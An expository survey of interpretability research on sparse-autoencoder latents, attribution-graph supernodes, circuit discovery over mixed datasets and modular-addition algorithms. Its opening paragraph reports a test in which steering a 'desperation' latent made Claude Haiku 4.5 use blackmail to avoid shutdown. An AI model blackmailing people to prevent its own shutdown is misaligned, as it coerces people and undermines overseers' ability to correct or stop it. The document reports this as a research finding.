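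Claude Haiku 4.5 has several latents related to desperation. In a test scenario where the model could use blackmail to prevent its own shutdown, it normally refuses. Strengthening one of these latents made it blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. The one that caused blackmail was the only one whose connections suggested a role in acting on desperation rather than discussing it.

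Other researchers have separated what activates a latent from what it does. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish input features, which respond to particular tokens and are common in early layers, from output features, which promote particular tokens and are common in late layers. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) defines two related scores for SAE latents, both based on the tokens the logit lens lists for each latent. The input score measures how well those tokens match the texts that activate the latent, and the output score measures how well they match the latent's effect on the text the model generates. Latents with high output scores were much better for steering, whereas those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the intended concept.

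### The shape of a latent's effects

A steering test on one prompt measures a latent's effect in only one context, which can be misleading, as latent A shows. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) introduced Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), which removes the same latent in many contexts and compares the effects.

In each context $c$, they compute the SAE's reconstruction of the activation twice, once in full ($\bar h$) and once without latent $j$ ($\hat h_j$). They run the rest of the model from both versions and take the difference:

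$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi^{(c)}(\hat h_j) - \phi^{(c)}(\bar h).$$

Here $\phi^{(c)}$ gives the logits, the model's scores for every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. Starting both runs from a reconstruction keeps the SAE's errors from distorting the comparison. The differences from all contexts form a cloud of points, and FEGA describes its shape.

The simplest possibility is that removing the latent always pushes the logits in the same direction. To test this, Hoang and colleagues divide each difference by its length, giving unit vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and average the similarity of all pairs:

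$$C_{ray} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k.$$

A value near 1 means the latent has a single, predictable effect, which people often assume when they steer with a latent. If the value is lower, FEGA checks whether the effects point in opposite directions along one axis, form a few bundles, or stay within a few dimensions. Many clouds of effects are diffuse, and others fit none of these descriptions.

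Hoang and colleagues applied FEGA to three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 latents, at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They compared value-like latents, which carry fixed information such as a fact about France, with pointer-like latents, which support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word. The names come from programming, where a pointer is the address where a value is stored.

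Hoang and colleagues took their value-like latents from RAVEL, the benchmark of facts about cities, by learning which latents to swap to change a city's country. For pointer-like latents, they used four tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt. In one, the model reads a series of random words, then part of the series again, and has to copy the word that came next. In another, it applies rules about invented words, such as "Every storpist is a stopin". In a third, it gives the label that the prompt has attached to certain words, and in the last it translates, which also requires stored knowledge. They kept latents that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples and similarly consistent across different sets of prompts.

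The table adds up the results for the three SAEs. It leaves out value-like latents with fewer than eight usable contexts. Some pointer-like latents count more than once because they were active in several tasks.

| Shape of the effects | Value-like | Pointer-like |
|---|---|---|
| Single direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Low-dimensional | 2,032 (19%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Axis or a few bundles | 26 (0.2%) | 0 |
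| Diffuse | 2,589 (24%) | 74 (31%) |
| Undefined | 5,960 (56%) | 159 (67%) |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

Effects that lie along a single direction are rare for both kinds of latent. Value-like latents have low-dimensional effects much more often than pointer-like ones, but the two samples also differ in other ways. The search for value-like latents selected 12,900 from one SAE, about a fifth of its dictionary, so many of them may have little to do with countries. Some value-like latents also had as few as eight contexts, and eight effects can't span more than eight dimensions. Pointer-like latents were active almost everywhere in their tasks, so they would usually have had more contexts, up to the limit of 64. Having fewer contexts could explain part of why value-like latents have low-dimensional effects more often.

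### One operation, many outputs

The pointer-like latents can lead to the opposite of the mistake with "green". Suppose a latent helps a model copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and removing it lowers only the logit of that word. In two prompts the word is "apple", and in a third it is "car". The two "apple" effects have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to the "car" effect, so $C_{ray}$ is 1/3. If every prompt had a different word, $C_{ray}$ would be 0 and each prompt would add a new dimension to the cloud. Grouping by output effect would then wrongly split a single copying operation into an "apple" feature, a "car" feature and so on.

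The effects have nothing in common if we record which word's logit falls, but they are all the same if we record whether the model still copies the right word. Hoang and colleagues used something close to the second measure when they removed whole sets of pointer-like latents and counted correct answers. In one SAE, removing nine latents reduced accuracy on the labelling task from 100% to 18%, while removing similarly active sets of other latents left it at 94% on average. Accuracy fell more than in the controls for all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although in one case it fell by only about 4 points.

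These tests show that each set matters for its task, but not that every latent in the set does. A diffuse cloud is not by itself a sign of a shared operation, because a latent that contributes to many unrelated computations would also have scattered effects. Removing a latent always changes the activation along the same direction, by an amount that depends on how active the latent was, so the variety in the direction of its effects must come from later layers. Those layers might use the latent as an instruction to copy, or they might use it for something different in each context. A researcher would have to trace them to find out.

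### Supernodes

Researchers who trace how latents interact face the same choice between standards of similarity. An attribution graph describes how a model produced one output on one prompt. Its nodes include the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the candidate outputs, and its links estimate how much each node directly contributed to another. Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, so researchers make it readable by combining latents with similar roles into supernodes. Annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026).

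Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the manual method with a model that completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents are active on "Digital". They respond to the word in different contexts and with different capitalisation, but all three feed the same later nodes, and only the word's first letter, D, matters here. The researchers therefore group them into one supernode. For a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, one supernode even includes a latent that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan".

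A supernode is thus a claim about one prompt. In a text where capital letters matter, the three latents for "Digital" could have different roles. Ameisen and colleagues also use different standards of similarity depending on what they want to explain, grouping latents by the contexts that activate them, the tokens they promote or their links. They tried clustering latents automatically by their directions or by the links in the graph, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

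Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, label and group latents automatically by recording how each one responds to a few short test prompts, or probes. For example, one latent is active on "is" in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Across the probes, it is most active on whichever function word comes just before "capital", so their rules label it "Say (capital)". They then group latents with the same type of role and the same name into a supernode.

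A November 2025 version of this work compared the behavioural grouping with two alternatives on a single 39-node graph about Michael Jordan's sport. One, the cosine method, grouped latents by how similar their activity was across the tokens of the original prompt. The other grouped them by layer and influence.

| Score | Behavioural | Cosine | Layer and influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members peak on the same token | 0.425 | 0.183 | 0.301 |
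| Members have similar activity patterns | 0.762 | 0.130 | 0.415 |
| Compactness (silhouette score) | 0.124 | −0.386 | 0.707 |

The behavioural grouping is well ahead on the first two scores, but those scores measure much the same properties that it uses to form groups. Its rules name many latents after the token on which they peak and then merge those with the same name, so the members of a group should tend to peak on the same token. The cosine method used only the original prompt. The compactness score also favours one method, the one based on layer and influence, because it groups latents that are close together on those two measures.

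The comparison therefore favours the rule that defined the groups. Its author also tuned the thresholds on circuits included in the evaluation and ran no causal test of the groups at that stage. The result shows that the three methods produce different groups, but not that the behavioural ones are closer to the model's mechanisms.

### Scores that reward easy descriptions

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. A language model writes a description of each latent from its activating texts and the tokens it promotes or suppresses, then groups the descriptions into supernodes. The model has no information about the latent's layer, its position in the prompt or its links. Goel and colleagues found that activating texts and promoted tokens were barely enough to beat guessing on their look-alike groups, so this method would probably group the two "green" latents together.

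Patel and colleagues compared their automatic supernodes with human-made ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a description of a supernode and had to pick its member from ten descriptions of latents. It was right 81% of the time for the automatic supernodes, using the 50 most influential latents, and 67% for the human ones. In a second test, the model had to pick out texts that activate a member, and it scored 82% for both kinds of supernode. The automatic method did better only when the test used the same kind of information that the method had used to form its groups. Humans may have grouped latents by their role in the graph, which a list of descriptions doesn't show.

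Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, represent each latent by the activations on which it responds most strongly. The distance between two latents is the smallest total change needed to turn one set of activations into the other, so latents that respond in similar contexts are close together. To score the resulting groups, called supernodes, a language model described half of a supernode's members and then had to recognise the other half among outsiders. Grouping latents by this distance scored highest in three of four settings and practically tied for first in the other. Grouping them by their estimated influence on each other came last in three of the four. Influence may be a poor guide to shared function, or groups that are easy to describe may score well regardless of what the model does with them.

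### Intervening on whole groups

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, bring causal information into the grouping itself. They group neurons instead of latents, comparing them by how much each prompt token contributed to their activity and how much they contributed to each candidate output. If $s_{in}$ and $s_{out}$ are the cosine similarities of two neurons on these measures, with negative values set to zero, their overall similarity on a prompt is

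$$\frac{2\,s_{in}\,s_{out}}{s_{in}+s_{out}}.$$

Two neurons with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same tokens but push the output in opposite directions score 0. The rule therefore avoids merging neurons that look alike only on the input side. Arora and colleagues judged the clusters partly by a silhouette score based on the same profiles, so that score has the same weakness as the behavioural scores above.

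Their interventions are more informative. Llama 3.1 8B gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Ablating a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating a cluster about capital cities made "Texas" the top answer. Patel and colleagues report similar evidence for their simpler method. It found a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 similar questions. Suppressing that supernode made the right answer less likely, but the method's labels were too coarse for arithmetic.

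Birardi and Paulo later added interventions. They suppressed the supernodes for one state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. After searching for the best combination of supernodes and strength for each pair of states, they succeeded on 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. Similar searches succeeded on 0.7% of pairs with random latents and 4.2% with latents chosen for their influence. The supernodes worked less well on questions about painters, succeeding on 18.9%, compared with 7.1% for the influential latents. Part of the success is unsurprising, because amplifying latents labelled "Austin" and "Say (Austin)" should make "Austin" more likely, but the controls show that the labels pick out latents with the right effect.

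Intervening on a whole group of latents can still fail to reveal that they were wrongly merged. Suppose a researcher puts both "green" latents into one supernode and inhibits them together on the question about grass. The answer would probably change to "Red", as it did when Goel and colleagues inhibited B alone, and the researcher might conclude that the whole supernode produces the word "green". The researcher would have to inhibit each latent separately to discover that A contributes nothing here.

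## Does one task, or one answer, come from one mechanism?

Inhibiting several latents together can hide the fact that only one of them matters. Similarly, averaging over many examples can hide differences in how a model computes them. Researchers who want to know how a model adds numbers usually collect hundreds of sums and look for one circuit behind all of them. This groups the sums by behaviour, because the same rule links each question to its answer, but the model may not compute every sum in the same way.

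### Averaging over a dataset

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual procedure. For each of $n$ examples, researchers estimate how much each edge $e$ between two components contributes to the correct answer, then take the average:

$$s_D(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e; x_i).$$

They rank the edges by this average and keep the smallest set of top edges that reaches a target level of faithfulness, usually at least 80%. Faithfulness is

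$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds a wrong answer's. $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with nothing intact. Any part that is not intact takes its activations from a run on an altered prompt. If the margin is 5 in the full model, 4 with only the circuit intact and 1 with nothing intact, faithfulness is 3/4. The score exceeds 1 when the margin is larger with only the circuit intact than in the full model, and it can also be negative.

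This procedure returns one circuit whatever the dataset contains. Suppose half of the examples depend on edge A and half on edge B, and each edge adds 2 to the margin on its own half. Each edge's average effect over the whole dataset is 1, so the procedure includes both in the circuit. The circuit is faithful to every example, although no example depends on both edges.

### One circuit for two tasks

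To see whether this happens in practice, Rai and colleagues mixed examples from different tasks on purpose. They used four tasks:

- **Arithmetic:** the model completes sums such as "10 + 50 =".
- **Entity binding:** the model reads which object is in which box, then names the object in one of the boxes.
- **Indirect object identification (IOI):** the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary".
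- **Sequence completion:** the model continues a repeated series of words.

Researchers found one circuit for arithmetic, one for entity binding and one for an equal mix of both tasks. Each circuit contained 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested every circuit on new examples of both tasks.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
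| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The arithmetic circuit is almost useless on entity-binding examples, and the entity-binding circuit is almost useless on arithmetic examples, so the two tasks seem to depend on different mechanisms. The circuit from the mixture works on both tasks. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither, so it looks like a combination of the two circuits rather than a new mechanism that serves both tasks.

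All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges, yet it is as faithful on arithmetic. More than half of the arithmetic circuit's edges must therefore be dispensable or replaceable, which explains how two tasks can fit into a circuit of the same size.

Rai and colleagues tried ten combinations of model and task pair with their main attribution method, and the mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both tasks in all ten. In GPT-2, the sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, while the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. When IOI prompts made up only 30% of the examples, the mixed circuit was still 88% as faithful on IOI as a circuit found on IOI alone.

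The result depends on how researchers estimate attribution. With a cruder method, the mixed circuit for arithmetic and entity binding scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it covered mainly arithmetic. The original pattern still appeared in seven of the nine combinations tested with that method, and in one test that ablated each edge directly. Rai and colleagues conclude that a faithful circuit can combine several mechanisms, though not every mixture produces a faithful circuit.

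### Does a circuit transfer between versions of one task?

Sums and boxes are clearly different tasks, but an ordinary dataset could contain a less obvious mixture. To look for one, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of the four tasks. Some versions had more items to track, some had different wording, and some replaced names with letters. For each version, they found a circuit on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others.

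For versions $i$ and $j$ of a task, they measured how much worse $i$'s circuit did on $j$'s prompts than $j$'s own circuit:

$$\Delta_{i\to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j).$$

They counted a transfer as failed if this shortfall exceeded the variation expected from the choice of test prompts. They compared 136 pairs of versions across three models.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
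|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Small shortfalls also count as failures in the table. In arithmetic, for instance, no circuit fell short by more than about 0.03.

The threshold accounts for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit. This second source of variation could be large, since two circuits can differ noticeably even when they are found on the same kind of prompt. When Rai and colleagues found circuits on two separate halves of the same version's prompts, the circuits had an edge overlap of 0.58 (58% of the edges in either circuit were in both). Random circuits of that size would have an overlap of 0.026.

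One of the largest failures concerns position in a list. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read a list of eight objects in eight boxes, and each version of the task asked about a different place in it. For each place tested, the table compares the circuits found on the first and last places with the circuit found on that place.

| Place being tested | First-place circuit | Last-place circuit | That place's own circuit |
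|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| 2nd | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 3rd | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 4th | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 5th | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 6th | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 7th | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 8th | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The first-place circuit gets slightly worse along the list and then fails at the last place, where it scores 0.27 and the last-place circuit scores 0.93. The last-place circuit works at every place, and it beats the first-place circuit on first-place questions. Someone who found only the first-place circuit and called it "the entity-binding circuit" would be wrong about how the model answers questions about the eighth box.

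### What one-way transfer can mean

Rai and colleagues offer two explanations for one-way transfer. One version's mechanism may contain the other's, or the two versions may use distinct mechanisms that partly overlap.

Suppose a model adds 12 and 34 with one set of edges, and adds 17 and 35 with the same set plus a few more that carry the 1. A circuit found on sums with carrying will also work on sums without it, but a circuit found on sums without carrying will fail on sums that need it. One mechanism contains the other, and the larger circuit correctly describes how the model adds.

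Now suppose the model has two ways of adding. It uses method P for all sums written in digits, but for sums written in words it uses P on some and Q on others. A circuit found on the sums in words will include both methods, so it will transfer to the sums in digits, but the circuit found on digits will again fail to transfer to words. Here the larger circuit wrongly merges two mechanisms, like the circuit for sums and boxes. The transfer scores look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher could trace individual examples and check whether the model uses all of the larger circuit on each one or only part of it.

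Another possible explanation is that some circuits are poor. In Qwen, the circuit for three-box lists scored only 0.41 on three-box prompts, while the circuit for five-box lists scored 1.15 on them. The three-box circuit also did badly on five-box lists, so the pair counts as one-way transfer. But a circuit that does this badly on its own prompts is weak evidence about whether the mechanism changes with list length. General weakness doesn't explain the failure at the eighth place as easily, because the first-place circuit did reasonably well at the other seven.

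Rai and colleagues therefore treat the seven pairs that transfer in neither direction as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. The most convincing are the three that compare names with letters in IOI, one in each model. In the letter version, the model completes sentences such as "Person X gave a drink to Person". In GPT-2, the name circuit scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On names, the letter circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. One plausible reason is that each letter follows the word "Person", so the model can partly rely on copying what followed that word earlier.

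Other pairs among the seven are less clear, and the size of the shortfall is often more informative than the category. In Qwen, the eighth-place circuit scored 0.92 on fourth-place questions, compared with 0.98 for the fourth-place circuit, a shortfall that only just exceeded the threshold. The first-place circuit fell much further short on eighth-place questions, but that pair isn't among the seven because the eighth-place circuit works on first-place questions.

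### Grouping examples before looking for circuits

If a dataset may contain several mechanisms, one remedy is to divide the examples before averaging. Rai and colleagues propose a method called DCD-Cluster, which resembles gradient clustering but compares examples by the edges they use rather than by the gradients of the weights:

1. Estimate every edge's contribution to each example separately. This gives each example about 30,000 numbers in GPT-2 and about a million in Llama.
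2. For each example, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total attribution. Set those edges to 1 and all others to 0.
3. Compress the resulting list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the examples differ most.
4. Group the examples with K-means.
5. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

Rai and colleagues chose the number of clusters by comparing how tightly the real examples clustered with how tightly random points would. When they mixed examples from different tasks, every cluster in all three models contained examples of only one task. In GPT-2, for example, the circuits found on clusters of sequence-completion prompts were faithful on that task, but their faithfulness was close to zero on almost all IOI prompts. The reverse was true of the IOI circuits. When they divided the same examples at random, each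 circuit worked on both tasks.

Dividing a single task was harder. The automatic rule produced too many groups, so Rai and colleagues set the number to the known number of versions. The method then largely separated the versions in the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction. All of the IOI examples and 87 to 99% of the entity-binding examples fell into clusters dominated by one version, compared with 50% for a random division. In four of the seven pairs, circuits from different clusters clearly covered different versions. Random divisions produced this pattern in two of the seven, so some of this structure can arise by chance. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups.

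The method can also separate examples that the model may treat alike. In Llama, sums of two numbers and sums of three always fell into different clusters, yet their circuits were interchangeable. Each circuit scored 0.93 on sums of two numbers and 0.90 on sums of three. If one mechanism handles both kinds of sum, the clustering wrongly split it. The two circuits had an edge overlap of only 0.36, below the median of 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction. Comparing lists of edges, whether for single examples or whole circuits, is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether two circuits do the same thing.

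Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms. The method assumes that the attributions are accurate, and its results depend on several choices about how to compress and group them. Someone also has to work out what the examples in a cluster have in common, and it isn't yet clear how to assign a new example to a cluster.

### Several mechanisms behind one prompt

Other researchers have found several mechanisms within these tasks using different methods. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how models retrieve facts from lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". They ran a model on this list with a question about what Tim loves, and on a second list, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann. They then replaced the residual stream at the last position of the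 first run with the one from the second.

The model's answer after this interchange intervention depends on what the transplanted activation contains. If it contains the answer's position, second in the list, the model should output "jam". If it contains the name "Ann", the model should look Ann up in the first list and output "ale". If it contains a pointer to the word "pie", the model should output "pie". In further tests, Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguished such a pointer from an activation that already held the answer.

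All three mechanisms appeared in nine models. When the list contained 20 groups of three items, position controlled the answer near the beginning and the end but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the other two mechanisms mattered more. A model of the process that combined all three mechanisms had 95% agreement with the language models' output probabilities.

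These results don't neatly explain the failure at the eighth box. The first-place circuit worked worse at the last place than in the middle, whereas one might expect the opposite if the model relies on position at both ends of a list. Perhaps the model uses different connections to find the first and last entries, even though it relies on position for both. Lists of eight boxes may also be too short for the model to have much trouble in the middle.

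The three mechanisms can also act together on a single prompt, raising the scores of different words. In that case, dividing the prompts into groups can't separate the mechanisms, just as it couldn't separate the two steps in continuing a numbered list. Rai and colleagues point to similar findings about factual recall, in which several independent mechanisms each add to the score of the right answer.

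Arithmetic seems to work this way too. According to *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), language models add with a "bag of heuristics" rather than one general procedure. The paper classifies one neuron, for example, as responding to results between 4 and 6, and the numbers this neuron promotes most include "5" and "05". The edges in the arithmetic circuits that transferred so well connect whole components, and a single MLP block can contain many such neurons. Two versions of a task can therefore share all the edges they need while using different heuristics inside the same block.

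In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. When an attention head attended strongly to a word, they split the outputs of earlier components into many small signals. They then removed the most influential signals, recording each one, until the head no longer attended to that word.

The circuits fell into distinct clusters, which depended on the order of the two names in GPT-2 and on smaller changes in wording in Pythia-160M. The GPT-2 result fits the one-way transfer that Rai and colleagues found between the two orders. Heads received different signals in different clusters, corresponding to different ways of identifying the right name. Across four languages, the circuits reused many components, but the signals between those components were often specific to a language. This difference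 would not show in a circuit that specifies only which components are connected.

### Many answers to one question

When a model gives many answers to the same question, those that mean the same thing may come from different mechanisms. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) group a model's answers by meaning and attribution together. They asked Qwen3-8B 300 ambiguous questions and sampled 500 different answers to each.

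They described each answer in two ways. A separate language model turned its meaning into a vector $e_n$ of length 1. For the attribution vector $a_n$, they estimated how much each transcoder latent active on the question directly raised or lowered the logits of the answer's tokens, and averaged over those tokens. They then looked for the grouping $C$ that minimises

$$H(C) + \beta\left[\gamma D^{(e)} + (1-\gamma) D^{(a)}\right].$$

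The entropy $H(C)$ is higher when there are more clusters of similar size, so it discourages unnecessary clusters. $D^{(e)}$ measures how much the answers in a cluster differ in meaning, using the average squared distance from the cluster's mean. $D^{(a)}$ measures how much they differ in attribution, using the average sum of absolute differences from the cluster's median. More probable answers get more weight throughout. A larger $\beta$ gives more clusters, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between meaning and attribution.

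The algorithm starts with one cluster and divides it whenever the gain in similarity exceeds the increase in entropy. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. Dividing the answers into two equal clusters increases entropy by $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If this lowers $D^{(a)}$ from 4 to 2, the gain is 1, so the algorithm makes the division. Differences in meaning alone could never justify it, because $D^{(e)}$ can't exceed 1 for vectors of length 1, so the gain would be at most 0.5.

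The same imbalance appears in the experiments. At these settings, $D^{(e)}$ was 0.18 and $D^{(a)}$ was 9.15, so meaning made up only about 2% of the combined error. In practice, a $\gamma$ of 0.5 groups the answers almost entirely by attribution, even though it gives the two terms equal weight.

Cho and colleagues compared their method with K-means run on meaning alone and on attribution alone, matching the entropy as closely as they could. Their method had the lowest combined error in 94% of the settings. But the comparison favours their method, which minimises exactly that error, while K-means minimises something else.

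In one row of their results, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, their method put practically all the answers to each question into a single cluster and had an error of 2.12. K-means used more clusters and had errors of 5.31 and 4.70. Dividing the answers can't increase this error if each cluster has the best possible centre, so the advantage can't come from better grouping. It probably comes largely from using medians rather than means as centres. In another test, on Gemma3-4B, K-means on attribution alone had the lower error in four of nine settings.

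The steering test is more informative. For each cluster, Cho and colleagues picked the most central answer and the 5 or 10 latents with the largest attributions for it. They varied the strength of these latents from zero to double and measured how the logits of the cluster's answers changed. If the answers share a mechanism, strengthening latents that favour the central answer should also raise the logits of the others.

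| Latents chosen from | Correlation between steering strength and change in logits |
|---|---|
| The central answer of a joint cluster | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| A random answer in a joint cluster | 0.10 to 0.22 |
| The central answer of a meaning-only cluster | −0.13 to 0.05 |

In the last row, latents that supported one answer did not reliably support other answers with a similar meaning. Grouping answers by meaning would therefore be a poor way to find answers that depend on the same latents. The joint clusters did better, but the correlations are modest. The comparison also leaves out clusters based on attribution alone, so it can't show whether including meaning helped.

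The results were mixed on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In Qwen3-4B, the correlations for joint clusters were between 0.31 and 0.52, but a random answer from the cluster worked as well as the central one, as would be expected if the members of a cluster depend on similar latents. In Qwen3-8B, the correlations were close to zero for every method.

Even when steering works, the shared mechanism may not be the one a researcher cares about. Cho and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B who sang "If God Was One of Us", and the model invented many different singers. When they sorted the answers into three clusters, the clusters followed the form of the sentence rather than the singer. One contained answers that named solo artists and put the song's title in bold, another contained answers that named bands and described their members, and the third contained answers that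 left the title plain. Each attribution vector averages over all the tokens of an answer, and only a few of those tokens name the singer. Answers naming Gloria Gaynor and another solo singer could therefore fall in the same cluster because the model wrote the rest of the sentence in the same way, even if it produced the two names by different mechanisms.

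## When do two different circuits count as the same mechanism?

Llama's two addition circuits were interchangeable although they shared few edges, so comparing parts doesn't settle whether two circuits are the same mechanism. Researchers also disagree about whether much smaller networks that only do modular addition contain one algorithm or two, even though they can describe these networks with formulas.

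### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with $p = 59$. Many of the networks learned to place each number $t$ on a circle at the angle $wt$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$. The whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency, and a network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

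The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles:

1. Represent $a$ as the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, and $b$ in the same way.
2. Multiply the coordinates to find the point at the summed angle:
$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb, \qquad \sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb.$$
3. Score each possible answer $c$ by how well its point lines up with this one:
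$$Q_{clock} = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc = \cos w(a+b-c).$$

The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer. Step 2 requires the network to multiply something that depends on $a$ by something that depends on $b$, which attention can do. The Pizza algorithm avoids this multiplication:

1. Represent $a$ and $b$ as points on the circle, as before.
2. Find the midpoint between them:
$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$
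3. Double the midpoint's angle but keep its distance from the centre. Absolute values nearly achieve this, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$.
4. Score each possible answer as in the Clock algorithm, which gives
$$Q_{pizza} = \Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

A ReLU unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the MLP block can compute an absolute value by adding the outputs of two units: $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$.

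On the 12-hour clock with $k=1$, each hour is 30°. For 2 + 6, the points are at 60° and 180°, and their midpoint is halfway out from the centre at 120°. For 0 + 8, the points are at 0° and 240°, and their midpoint is halfway out on the opposite side, at 300°. Doubling 120° gives 240°, and doubling 300° gives 600°, which is 240° after a full turn, so both sums give 8. Midpoints for the same answer lie along one line through the centre, in two opposite slices of the circle, hence the name "Pizza".

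The two algorithms give different scores to pairs with the same sum:

| Sum | Difference | Clock score for 8 | Clock lead over 7 and 9 | Pizza score for 8 | Pizza lead over 7 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 3 + 5 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| 2 + 6 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 1 + 7 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The Pizza algorithm can't answer 1 + 7, because the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle and their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the algorithm can't use it to tell whether the answer is 8 or 10. When $p$ is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. A network can compensate by using more circles, since numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another.

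### The case for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention gives every input the same weight. They concluded that the first used the Clock algorithm and the second used the Pizza algorithm.

The first evidence came from gradients. If a network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, the same small change to either one has the same effect on the output. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing $E_a$ depends on $E_b$, so the two gradients differ. The gradients' average cosine similarity was 0.99 in the constant-attention network and 0.33 in the ordinary one. A high value is expected with constant attention, which adds the embeddings before the MLP block processes them.

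Zhong and colleagues found more evidence in the outputs. They measured the spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference and divided it by the spread among all pairs. This ratio, which they called distance irrelevance, was 0.17 in the constant-attention network, where the difference largely determined the logit, and 0.85 in the ordinary one.

They also kept one circle of embeddings at a time and removed the rest. In the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula 75%. The 75% is weak support for the Clock formula, because Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, found that each formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial logits made with the other. With one circle left, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences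 between the inputs, whereas the ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these two extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from one pattern to the other. Wider networks needed stronger attention to show the Clock pattern. The comparison covers only networks with circular embeddings, about a third of the one-layer networks they trained.

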